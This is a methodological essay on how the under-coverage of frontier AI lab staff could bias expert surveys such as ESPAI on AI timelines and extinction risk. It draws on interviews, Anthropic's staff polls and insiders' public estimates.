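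Studies of university staff show that matching on this scale is feasible. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) links 310,303 American faculty members to OpenAlex, a database with more than 100 million author records. The method first narrows the search by surname to about eight candidates per person, then accepts the best one only if it is clearly ahead of the second. Only about 2.8% of the faculty had no plausible candidate.

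Lab staff would be harder to match than professors. Nearly every professor has published something, so a missing match is usually a mistake, but a lab engineer may have no match because they haven't published, which is what the exercise is meant to measure. *Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026), which uses similar data, warns that errors remain for people with common names and few publications, as many lab employees have.

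The effect of these errors can be worked out. Let c be the true coverage rate, s the fraction of listed staff whom the method finds, and f the fraction of unlisted staff whom it wrongly matches to a namesake. The measured rate m is then:

m = s × c + f × (1 − c)

If s is 95% and f is 5%, a true coverage rate of 25% is measured as 27.5%, which is close enough, but a true rate of 5% is measured as 9.5%, nearly double. False matches inflate the estimate most when few lab staff are on the list, because more unlisted people can then be wrongly matched. Checking a sample by hand would give estimates of s and f, which could be used to correct the measured rate.

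Recent authors are also harder to match to database profiles. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) could not find an OpenAlex profile for 2% of authors who first appeared between 2010 and 2024. For those who first appeared in 2025, the figure was 11%, because outside databases take time to add new work. About 15% of all authors matched more than one profile, so counting profiles would count some people twice. Using the conferences' own lists would avoid much of the delay, but not the confusion between people with the same name.

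Even with perfect matching, this method would measure coverage only of the people named in the report. It would miss staff who spent the year on other projects, and it could not include labs that name no contributors. People credited on a flagship model may also publish less than their colleagues in safety or scientific research, in which case the result would understate coverage of the whole lab.

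AI Impacts could find ℓ more directly by recording the employer of every author it collected, or of a few thousand chosen at random. It has their names, and has already looked up 958 of them for its check on nonresponse. Recording employers would show how many authors worked at each frontier lab, but AI Impacts would still need a staff count from the labs to calculate a coverage rate.

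## How far the missing staff could shift the results

A survey that reaches almost no lab employees can still give nearly the same answer as one that reaches them all. The error depends on how much of the target population is missing and how far the missing people disagree with those on the list. Call the missing fraction *m*, the average answer among covered people Y<sub>c</sub>, and the average among missing people Y<sub>m</sub>. The average for the whole population is then:

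Y = (1 − m) × Y<sub>c</sub> + m × Y<sub>m</sub>

A survey of covered people alone gives Y<sub>c</sub>. Subtracting the true average leaves the bias:

Y<sub>c</sub> − Y = m × (Y<sub>c</sub> − Y<sub>m</sub>)

The bias is the fraction of people the survey misses times the difference between their average answer and that of the people it reaches. If a tenth of the librarian's town has no library card, and they want the library to close two hours later on average than cardholders do, the average closing time in her survey will be 12 minutes too early.

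Because *m* is a fraction of the whole target population, it is usually much smaller than the fraction of lab staff who are missing. In the earlier invented example, the list of 21,800 names left out 1,500 of the labs' 2,000 researchers. That is three quarters of the lab staff but only 6.4% (1,500 / 23,300) of all researchers, listed and unlisted. Outsiders do not know the real figure, but a round 5% is enough to illustrate the arithmetic.

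### The effect on the 2047 date

The formula also works for ESPAI's HLMI date, because the surveyors averaged probabilities and not dates. For any year *t*, the forecast of the whole population is a weighted mixture of two curves, F<sub>c</sub> for the researchers whom the survey covers and F<sub>m</sub> for the missing lab staff:

F(t) = (1 − m) × F<sub>c</sub>(t) + m × F<sub>m</sub>(t)

The covered researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. If the missing 5% were all certain that it would arrive by then, the combined figure would be 0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 100%, or 52.5%. If they all gave it no chance, the figure would be 47.5%. These are the limits, since a probability can't be above 100% or below zero. If the missing staff gave 90% on average, the combined figure would be 52%.

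A small group has so little effect because Grace and colleagues averaged probabilities rather than years. They recorded an answer of "never" as a date 100 million years away. If they had averaged the years, one such answer among the 1,714 would have put the mean more than 58,000 years in the future. In an average of probabilities, that answer adds zero to the total and can change the result by at most one part in 1,714.

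If the missing 5% were all certain of HLMI, the whole population would reach 50% when the published authors' curve reached (0.5 − 0.05) / 0.95, or 47.4%. That curve rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, an average of two points a year, so the 50% date would be a little over a year earlier. The curve is probably flatter around 2047 than in its early years, and at half the average slope the date would be about two and a half years earlier. If the missing staff all gave HLMI no chance, the date would be later by a similar amount.

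The FAOL date is easier to move. Its curve takes 79 years to rise from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, so the same change in probability would move the date by five years or more. Lab staff who expect HLMI very soon would also affect the early part of the HLMI curve more than the middle. If the missing 5% had all been certain of HLMI by 2027, the forecast chance of HLMI by that year would have been 14.5% instead of 10%.

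These figures correct only for people who are not on the list. In the invented example, lab staff on the list also responded less often than other authors, so lab staff made up 1.4% of respondents but 8.6% of all researchers. If every lab researcher were certain of HLMI by 2047, correcting for both the missing staff and the lower response rate would raise the estimated chance of HLMI by that year from 50% to 53.6%.

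### Why a median can jump

ESPAI's extinction estimates are usually quoted as medians. Unlike an average, a median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. If five missing staff were added to 95 respondents and all gave higher answers than anyone else, the new median would fall at about the 53rd percentile of the original 95 answers. If all five gave lower answers than anyone else, it would fall at about the 47th.

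Because answers cluster on round numbers, a shift of three percentiles may leave the median unchanged or move it from 5% to 10%. On the general question about AI advances causing extinction or permanent disempowerment, the median was 5%, and 47% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more. If missing lab staff made up 5% of the population and all gave a probability of 10% or more, that share would rise to just under half, and the median would stay below 10%. If they made up 6%, the median would be 10%.

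The same calculation is possible for each of the questions about very bad outcomes, using the shares that Grace and colleagues report.

| Question in ESPAI 2023 | Median | Answered 10% or more | Missing fraction that could move the median across 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 47% | about 6% (upward) |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 51.4% | about 3% (downward) |
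| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 41.2% | about 15% (upward) |
| HLMI has an extremely bad long-run effect | 5% | 37.8% | about 20% (upward) |

The last column assumes that every missing person falls on the same side of 10%, so the real fractions would have to be larger to shift the medians. Still, the two medians at the top of the table are sensitive to who is sampled. A better sample could turn 5% into 10%, or the reverse, with hardly any change in what researchers think. The median for the long-run effect of HLMI is much less sensitive.

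Means don't jump in this way, but the missing staff could raise them more than lower them. The mean answer to the general extinction question was 16.2%. If the missing 5% all considered extinction certain, the mean would rise to 20.4%, and if they all considered it impossible, the mean would fall to 15.4%.

### Whose forecast is it?

So far every researcher has counted equally, so the missing staff have a weight of 5%, their share of the population. A reader who mainly wants to know what the builders of frontier systems expect would give them more weight. If published authors and lab staff each count for half, and all the lab staff are certain of HLMI by 2047, the combined figure is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 100%, or 75%. The 50% date could also move much further. If all the lab staff were certain of HLMI by 2035, the combined curve would reach 50% by that year even if every published author gave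 it no chance by then.

| Whose forecast the reader wants | Weight of the missing staff | Possible chance of HLMI by 2047 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI researchers | 5% | 47.5% to 52.5% |
| Published authors and lab staff, half each | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| Lab staff only, with a quarter of them on the list | 75% | 12.5% to 87.5% |

The bottom row assumes that the listed lab staff agree with other authors. Even with that assumption, the range is so wide that an author survey is almost useless for learning what lab staff think.

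There are good reasons to count every researcher equally. People usually cite the 2047 date as the opinion of the field, and most of the field works outside the frontier labs. Grace and colleagues also point out that the average of many predictions can be fairly accurate even when most of them are poor. Averaging works best when people make different mistakes. Two thousand employees of a few companies see much of the same evidence and have similar incentives, so their errors may cancel out less than those of two thousand people at hundreds of universities.

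O'Donovan and colleagues argue that a few technology leaders and prominent scientists already dominate the public debate, and that readers should be sceptical of people who assess a technology in which they have a financial stake. The same political objection applies to giving half the weight to the companies' own staff, because that would add to the influence the companies already have.

The argument for giving lab staff extra weight is that they know more about the subject. ESPAI's task questions are explicitly about what the best-resourced labs could build, and the arrival of HLMI also depends on budgets, computing hardware and unpublished results that few outsiders see. Most published authors have not studied the question closely. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had previously given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would be developed. This is a reason to ask the people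 building the systems before polling the wider field, though builders are not always the best judges of when they will finish.

O'Donovan's team cites research in the sociology of technology suggesting that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed. If that holds for the labs, their staff may give less extreme probabilities than the calculations assume. For example, a lab average of 60% by 2047 would move the equally weighted figure only to 55%. However, the London survey compares AI researchers with the public, so it does not show whether lab staff are less certain than academics.

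A survey's results can depend heavily on whom it asks. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Karger and colleagues, who asked several groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% among superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests), 3% among AI experts, and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk, though only 15 specialists took part. The highest median is about twelve times the lowest, and reweighting the answers within any one group would probably not produce a difference that large.

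The missing lab staff can hardly change a survey's description of opinion in the field, because that description should weight everyone equally. In a prediction of when HLMI will arrive, their weight should depend on how much they know that others don't, and neither 5% nor 50% measures that. Surveyors could avoid choosing a weight by publishing the two groups' forecasts side by side, if they had enough lab answers to draw a separate curve.

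### What industry respondents answered

Within these limits, the actual shift depends on how much lab staff disagree with other researchers. ESPAI gives indirect evidence of this, because some of its respondents work in industry. The survey asked everyone to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, and Grace and colleagues report the medians by employer.

| Long-run effect of HLMI | Industry | Academia |
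|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

The columns do not add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median. Industry respondents were slightly more hopeful than academics but gave the same median probability to an extremely bad result. Both groups again gave a median of 5% when asked specifically about human extinction.

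Industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, so a surveyor might want to give more weight to the industry researchers who did answer. If 20% of non-respondents worked in industry, for example, then so did about 12% of respondents and about 19% of everyone invited. Each industry answer should then count about 1.5 times and each academic answer about 0.9 times. Under the preprint's wording of the 61% figure, the industry weight would be 1.6.

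The extinction median stays at 5% whatever the weights given to industry and academic respondents. In each group, at least half answered 5% or less and at least half answered 5% or more, so the same is true of any combination of the two. The median for extremely good outcomes was 10% before reweighting and must lie between 10% and 12.75% afterward. It might well stay at 10%, because people tend to give round numbers.

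Neither the preprint nor the journal version gives separate HLMI dates for industry and academia, though Grace and colleagues have published the anonymized responses, which may allow others to make the comparison. Raising industry's weight from 12% to 19% would shift the aggregate by about 7% of the difference between the two groups. For example, if industry respondents gave HLMI by 2047 a probability 20 points higher than academics did, the aggregate probability would rise from 50% to about 51%.

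The team reports that most demographic characteristics had no statistically significant association with answers about HLMI. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because small groups would reveal only large differences. The comparisons of HLMI dates by citations and by time in the field used 229 and 208 respondents, each divided into four groups of 36 to 65 people. If the employer comparison used a sample of similar size, it might have included fewer than 30 people from industry.

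A large disagreement between groups can have little effect on a survey's overall result when correcting for nonresponse changes their weights only slightly. Respondents with Asian undergraduate degrees expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest, and people in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average author. Those with Asian degrees made up about 39% of the respondents whose HLMI answers appear in the regional comparison. Correcting for the response gap would raise their share to about 46% and bring the forecast date forward by roughly 0.07 × 11 years, or less than one year. The calculation is approximate, partly because where people studied is not always where they live now.

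### People who have thought about it more

Lab staff may also resemble the respondents who have thought most about advanced AI. On the extinction questions, people who had given the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little or very little. Grace and colleagues caution that worry may have led some people to think about the subject, so thinking about it did not necessarily raise their estimates.

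The paper also reports a much larger gap, which is probably a mistake. In one table, 71% of those who had thought more gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%, against 34% of those who had thought less. But another table gives a median of 5% for the same outcome among those who had thought more, which is impossible if 71% of them were above 10%. The 71% was most likely swapped with the 41% printed for extremely good outcomes. Figures of 41% and 34% would fit the overall result, in which 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance.

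If the correct figure is 41%, respondents who had thought more were only slightly more worried. Adding a missing 5% who answered like them would barely change the overall 38%.

### Firms and universities in the London survey

O'Donovan and colleagues also compared respondents in firms with those in universities. Of their whole sample, 77% worked in universities or research organizations and 23% in industry or the public sector. The table lists differences in respondents' greatest worry about AI and in how many thought companies should need a creator's explicit permission to train models on text or images.

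| Answer | Firms | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Most worried about hype | 7% | 4% |
| Most worried about jobs | 9% | 7% |
| Most worried about the environment | 0% | 2% |
| Companies should need explicit permission | 43% | 47% |

People in firms were also more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. But similar proportions in each sector said that most people do not understand the potential risks, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. The London team reports differences by employer for some worries, but not for existential risk.

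Most of these gaps are small, and some may be chance. The team gives no significance level for the difference on jobs, and reports the same p-value for hype, the environment and an unrelated comparison about privacy, which is an odd coincidence. Even if the figures are right, reweighting would barely change the results. If firms and universities each counted for half, the share most worried about hype would rise from 5.1% to 5.5%.

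The answers about hype also suggest that industry respondents are a poor stand-in for frontier lab staff. About half of the London respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as AI with broadly human-level abilities, is inevitable. Hype was the biggest worry for only 2% of those who agreed, against 10% of those who did not. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are all trying to build AGI, so their employees are presumably more likely than other researchers to expect it. If so, lab staff would probably worry less about hype than academics do, but industry respondents worried about it more. The typical industry respondent may work at an ordinary company and worry about hype after hearing too many sales pitches for AI.

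In the same comparison, 5% of the respondents who thought AGI inevitable were most worried about existential risk or alignment (making AI systems act on human values), compared with 1% of the others. Respondents' answers differed more by belief in AGI than by employer. If most lab staff think AGI is inevitable, their answers could differ from those of academics in ways that the industry figures do not show.

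### Could response rates differ twofold?

A defender of ESPAI could argue that only an implausibly large difference in response rates would overturn the main findings. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave HLMI at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run effect. If people with this view were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up 41% of the invited authors. That is less than a majority, but it would still be wrong to say that hardly any AI researchers are concerned.

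The neutral invitation and the $50 reward make a twofold gap less likely. But the emails linked to earlier ESPAI surveys and named some of the organizers, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, so anyone who recognized the project could have accepted or refused for that reason.

Response rates did differ between groups by nearly that much. If 12% of respondents and 19% of those invited worked in industry, academics were about 1.7 times as likely to respond. But this difference skews the results only if academics and industry staff hold different opinions. Even if every academic were worried and nobody in industry was, worried people would be just 1.7 times as likely to respond. ESPAI found similar medians for the two groups, so the industry gap probably has almost no effect on the risk estimates.

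The defence is weaker for people who are not on the list, because they have no chance of responding. In the invented example, 39 of 2,000 lab researchers answered, or about 2%, compared with 13% of the other authors. This more than sixfold gap has only a modest effect on the overall results because lab staff are a small part of the field.

### The critics' objections

Much of the criticism of the 2023 survey that Scientific American reported was about the questions rather than who was surveyed. Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part, pointed out that some questions told respondents to assume that HLMI would eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it. He objected that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how AI would cause it. Surveying more lab staff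 would not address either objection, because they would get the same questions.

People who object to the questions may refuse to answer them, so the survey would leave people out because of their opinions. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. Suppose all of them left because they found extinction far-fetched, and each would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance. Including them would cut the share of researchers giving it at least 5% from 58% to 49%, and the median would drop just below 5%. This is an extreme assumption, since many of the 492 may have been busy. If missing lab staff made up 5% of the population and all gave it less than a 5% chance, the share would fall only to 55%.

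Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, did not respond to her survey invitation. She told Scientific American that she generally ignores strangers' emails asking her to do more work. She suspected that people who get more email were underrepresented and that the sample was therefore too junior. The lower response rate among highly cited authors supports her suspicion, but those who did respond gave much the same answers as other respondents.

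| Respondents in ESPAI 2023 | Gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 57.8% |
| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% |
| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |
| 20 or more years in their field | 48.0% |

Weighting highly cited researchers more heavily would therefore barely change the result. Giving more weight to people with long experience would lower it somewhat, although nearly half of them also gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

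Mitchell also noted that the list left out two leading conferences on AI and ethics, FAccT and AIES. This coverage gap is like the one at the labs, and the same formula gives a limit on its effect. If researchers who study present-day harms are less concerned about extinction than ESPAI's respondents, adding them would lower the estimates, while adding lab staff might raise or lower them. Filling only one of these gaps could move the sample's average further from the opinion of the whole field, even though the sample would be larger.

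## What lab researchers say in interviews and company surveys

The effect of the missing lab staff on a survey's results depends on how much they disagree with published authors, and industry respondents in general are a poor guide to that. A few researchers have interviewed lab staff. Anthropic has also surveyed its own employees about the future of AI, and it relied on a much smaller staff poll when judging the risks of one of its models. None of these studies used ESPAI's questions, so none gives a date from lab staff that can be compared with ESPAI's 2047.

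### Interviews about automating AI research

The interviews have mostly been about automating AI research. If AI systems could do the work of the people who develop them, each generation could help build a better one, and progress might speed up sharply. In 2024, Owen interviewed eight researchers for the research group Epoch AI about the tasks that make up AI research and when AI might be able to do them. Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson discussed with five researchers what would hold progress back if AI had fully automated the work.

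Field, Douglas and Krueger ran a larger study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which also covered risk and regulation. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, a 14% response rate close to ESPAI's in 2023. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The team defined "frontier lab" as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

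| Employer | Participants | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab, current | 7 | Research scientists |
| Frontier lab, former | 4 | Research scientists |
| University | 9 | Three professors, one postdoc, five PhD students |
| Other industry | 3 | Two scientists at big technology companies, one startup founder |
| Nonprofit | 2 | A forecasting researcher and a research scientist |

Current and former lab staff made up 44% of this group, compared with 1.4% of respondents in the invented ESPAI example. Field and colleagues found their participants in three ways:

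- **Papers (7 people).** The team searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "intelligence explosion" and "AI automating ML research". It then wrote to authors who had built tools for AI-assisted research or had argued for or against an intelligence explosion.
- **Workshops (8 people).** These came from 2024 workshops at NeurIPS and ICLR, on subjects such as self-improving models and AI for writing code.
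- **Networks (10 people).** The team asked participants to recommend others, including people who might disagree with them. It also used contacts from ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a training program for AI safety researchers that funded the study.

Fifteen of the 25 therefore came from papers and workshops, much as ESPAI's respondents do. Only the network route could easily reach a lab employee who publishes nothing. All three routes also favored people who had already thought about AI improving itself. A lab engineer who finds the idea silly is unlikely to have written a paper on it, though a colleague might have suggested her as someone who would disagree. ESPAI's organizers left any mention of risk out of their invitation to avoid this kind of selection.

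### Where the labs and universities differed

Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The usual reason, given in 18 interviews, was that faster progress would make every other danger worse. In 17 interviews, participants feared that regulators and the public would not keep up. Those who expressed little concern were mostly academics, but at least four of the nine academics named it among the most severe risks, since only five participants did not.

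The groups differed more over how automation would happen. Most frontier lab scientists saw a fairly clear path to it through incremental improvements. Academics were more divided and more skeptical that growth would become explosive, and several expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. Former lab staff gave mixed answers even though they too had worked inside a lab, but there were only four of them.

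Participants' views did not always match where they worked. A professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce paradigm-shifting ideas, but expected AI to find much more efficient ways to pretrain models within a year or two. A scientist at a frontier lab rejected the "all or nothing view" of self-improvement and expected gradual change. Technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews, and only 14 participants had never worked at a frontier lab, so at least two of the doubters must have worked at one.

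Participants from both sides often agreed about what the obstacles were. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the bottleneck was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already generate many ideas. Eleven mentioned limited computing power, although some considered it an engineering problem that money and time would solve.

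The team's list of questions did not include one about when a milestone such as HLMI would arrive. One lab scientist came close to giving a date by citing a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures tasks by how long they would take a person and estimates the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. The scientist assumed that this length doubles every four months and guessed that it would reach 40 hours after five more doublings. That would take 20 months from the interview, until about the spring of 2027. A model that can complete a week's work half the time is a long way from one that does every task better than people, so this forecast can't be compared with ESPAI's.

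The clearest difference between employers was how much people talked about AI improving itself. Every interviewee from a frontier lab reported regular discussions of it at work and said that the company encouraged them. Academics had often given it little thought. One PhD student said that a researcher who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Few ESPAI respondents had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive, either. Regular discussion may make lab staff better informed, but it may also make them agree with one another.

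The interviews also suggest that published authors could become less well informed. Twenty participants clearly answered a question about what labs would do with a model that could speed up AI research. Ten expected labs to keep it internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, for example that it would vary by company. The most common reason given for keeping a model internal was to avoid helping competitors. In favor of release, participants pointed out that labs need revenue to satisfy investors, which is hard to earn from a model they don't sell. If the ten are right, published authors will judge the pace of progress without access to the most capable systems.

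### What 25 interviews can establish

Field developed the list of themes alone after reading the transcripts. For the charts comparing employers, the team gave each anonymized transcript to Anthropic's AI model Claude in a separate session and asked it to find relevant quotations and classify the person's position, or record no clear view. The team did not measure how often two coders would agree on a classification.

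In its published example prompt, the team also told Claude what type of organization the participant worked for. This weakens a comparison between employers. A human coder who knows that a speaker works at a frontier lab may interpret an ambiguous remark as confident, and a model could make the same mistake. The team could easily have left out the employer, though some participants would have revealed it in what they said.

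Some of the published counts are also hard to reconcile. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 interviewees expected labs or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable research systems for internal use. In the results section, ten people expected this and six gave mixed answers, for a total of 16 even if every mixed answer is counted. The abstract lists the concentration of power among the most frequent concerns, but it came up in only six interviews. The counts are probably best read as "most", "about half" or "a few".

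Even if the counts were exact, the margin of error would be wide with so few people. If the 25 were a random sample of AI researchers, the 95% confidence interval around 20 out of 25 would run from about 61% to 91%. All seven current lab scientists reported regular discussions about self-improving AI, but even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true figure as low as 59%.

Field and colleagues did not sample at random and don't claim to have measured a consensus. They deliberately looked for contrary opinions, which is a good way to collect arguments but not to find out how common each one is. Participants said their colleagues generally held similar views, which would extend the evidence beyond the 25 participants, but people may hear mostly from colleagues who agree with them.

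The interviews show that some people both inside and outside the labs are seriously concerned about automated AI research, and that some lab scientists doubt there will be an intelligence explosion. They also give people's reasons, which ESPAI's fixed questions mostly do not, and suggest questions for a larger survey of lab scientists and academics. For example, lab scientists and academics who agree on the risk but disagree about the obstacles might give similar extinction estimates but quite different HLMI dates. The interviews are not enough to establish whether they would, or how many years apart the dates would be.

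### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) draws on responses from far more lab employees. In August 2026, Anthropic asked its staff and a sample of US adults much the same questions. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults.

According to Park (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a detailed Korean summary of the report, survey respondents saw eight tasks, ranging from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. They said when AI would be able to do each one as well as a skilled professional. As in ESPAI's HLMI question, they were forecasting what would be technically possible, not what companies would actually use. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but their forecasts for the next few years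 differed.

| | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 1,334 | 10,980 |
| Dates in August 2026 | 9th to 12th | 11th to 23rd |
| Source of respondents | Internal poll, all departments | Online panel that people choose to join |
| Weighting | None | Weighted to match the US adult population |
| "Don't know" option | No, but staff could skip questions | Yes |
| Expect AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
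| Average share of own working time AI could cover by 2030 | 75% | 28% of workers' time |
| Expect AI able to do at least 80% of own work by 2030 | More than half | 5% of workers |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |

The two columns are slightly less comparable because US adults could answer "don't know", while unsure employees had to guess or skip the question. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of the adults chose "don't know", and Sacher and colleagues left those answers out. If the proportion was in that range for the Nobel question, about 31% to 34% of all the adults asked expected such a discovery by 2030.

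Neither the report's key findings nor Park's account of the method gives the number of employees invited or the response rate. A low response rate could inflate the staff figure if enthusiasts were more likely to take part. Even if every employee who did not respond would have said no to a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, the staff figure would still be above the public's 39% as long as more than 43% of employees had responded, because 43% of 91% is about 39%. The existence of a gap is therefore fairly certain unless participation was low, but its size is less certain.

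The 1,334 responses came from all departments, including sales, law and recruiting, where people may follow AI closely without knowing much about training it. A better survey of published researchers would try to add research staff, not these employees. Sacher and colleagues also stress that the answers are employees' personal expectations, not the company's plans or official forecast.

For this report, though, the main limitation is that the 52-point gap compares Anthropic's staff with the general public rather than with published AI researchers. The share among conference authors could be close to 91% or close to 39%. Some of the gap probably comes from working in AI at all, which ESPAI's respondents also do. To separate the effect of working at a lab, someone would have to ask published authors the same question in the same month.

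The 91% also cannot go into the formula for combining lab staff with other researchers. The formula needs the average probability that each group assigns to an event, and 91% is the share of people who chose a date by 2030. If every employee thought there was a 60% chance of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, nearly all of them might choose a date by then, although their average probability would be 60%. The event is also narrower than HLMI, since an AI system could make a great discovery in chemistry and still be worse than people at many other tasks.

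Opinions in the comparison group also changed quickly. Morning Consult, the polling company that ran the public survey, repeated it in mid-September with 7,613 people. The share of adults who expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. A one-month gap between surveys can therefore account for a difference of several points, and the ESPAI answers behind the 2047 date are from late 2023.

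### Different answers, similar reasoning

Sacher and colleagues examined whether staff and the public disagreed about what AI will be able to do or about how the economy will respond. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The team concluded that the two groups have much the same view of how the labor market works but different experiences of what AI can do.

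Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August, when the staff were surveyed, the AI agents that employees used interactively worked six hours for every hour a person worked. Employees who estimate how much of their job AI could do by 2030 may be extrapolating from a change they have already watched for a year. Most US workers, and presumably many academics, have seen much less of this change.

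Sacher and colleagues calculated the study's best-known economic figures by feeding each person's answers into an economic model built by Anthropic, which estimated the growth in 2030 that those answers implied. The median was 17.1% for the 1,093 employees and 5.4% for the 3,259 US adults who had answered all the necessary questions. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the difference. Staff who reported large time savings did not necessarily expect the US economy to grow by 17%.

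### Staff polls in safety reports

Anthropic has also used staff opinion to help decide whether a model is dangerous. In its February 2026 risk report, the company assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the model had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that they no longer set a useful upper limit on its abilities. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

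The survey asked whether, within three months, Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an "L4", an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Respondents could assume modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it carry out long tasks. Anthropic's conclusion depended on staff giving this less than a 50% chance. METR noted that one of the 16 respondents had never directly said the chance was below 50%, which leaves at most 15 direct answers in support. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

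If all 15 did answer that way, and if they were a random sample of staff, up to about 22% of their colleagues could still have disagreed. The 50% threshold is a bigger problem. Someone who thinks there is a 45% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher is counted as giving a reassuring answer, as is someone who thinks the chance is 1%. If all 15 answered 45%, the survey would count them as unanimously reassuring, even though their answers would be rather alarming. Outsiders would learn much more from the published probabilities than from the number of people below 50%.

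Still, an author survey could hardly answer this question. A professor could try the model, but she would know little about what a junior researcher at Anthropic does or how quickly the company could improve the tools. The staff were judging an existing model in a job they knew, over three months. They were also judging their own employer's product, so outsiders have reason to want a second opinion.

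An employee could answer no in this poll and still share the great optimism of the company-wide survey. They may be confident that Opus 4.6 will not replace a colleague by the summer, and equally confident that a later model will make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. These short-term doubts therefore don't show whether lab staff expect HLMI sooner or later than published researchers do.

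## What lab employees say in public

The best-known risk estimates from lab insiders come from social media posts and videos, most from September 2026. The speakers were not all answering the same question, so each chose which event to estimate and by what date. A few gave a probability of extinction, which readers can cautiously compare with ESPAI's medians.

### Coxon's resignation and the replies

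On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining research, most of it at OpenAI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months. In posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

That sentence describes other people's beliefs and contains no probability. Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but felt locked in a race (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). He told WIRED that colleagues call the next year or two "crunch time for humanity" (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). His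 warning was about future systems, not today's.

Lab staff who work on pretraining are probably the least likely to be listed as authors on papers, so Coxon's account comes from a part of the labs that surveys tend to miss. But he got most of his inside experience at the company whose staff he described as less concerned.

Several insiders backed his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10% "within the next decade". Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. Anna Wang, who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said the worry was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who left DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone.

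The words "common" and "many" could mean a fifth of the staff or four fifths. Hubinger, Marks and Turner worked on AI safety, which attracts people who think AI is dangerous. If Marks is right about seniority, the senior people journalists quote are more worried than the average employee.

Hubinger's reply and Coxon's post use different deadlines, so the reply can't supply the probability missing from the post. Someone could put the risk above 10% over ten years and below 1% by 2030. Hubinger later clarified that he considers today's models low risk, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*.

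Reuters reported on September 29 that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, sees at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction, which he called "ridiculously high". He gave the estimate in a video for frominside.ai, a project of the nonprofit Palisade Research. The story, which The Jerusalem Post carried as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, gives no time frame. Nanda also took part in the 2023 ESPAI round, so the survey had already reached one of the insiders the press now quotes.

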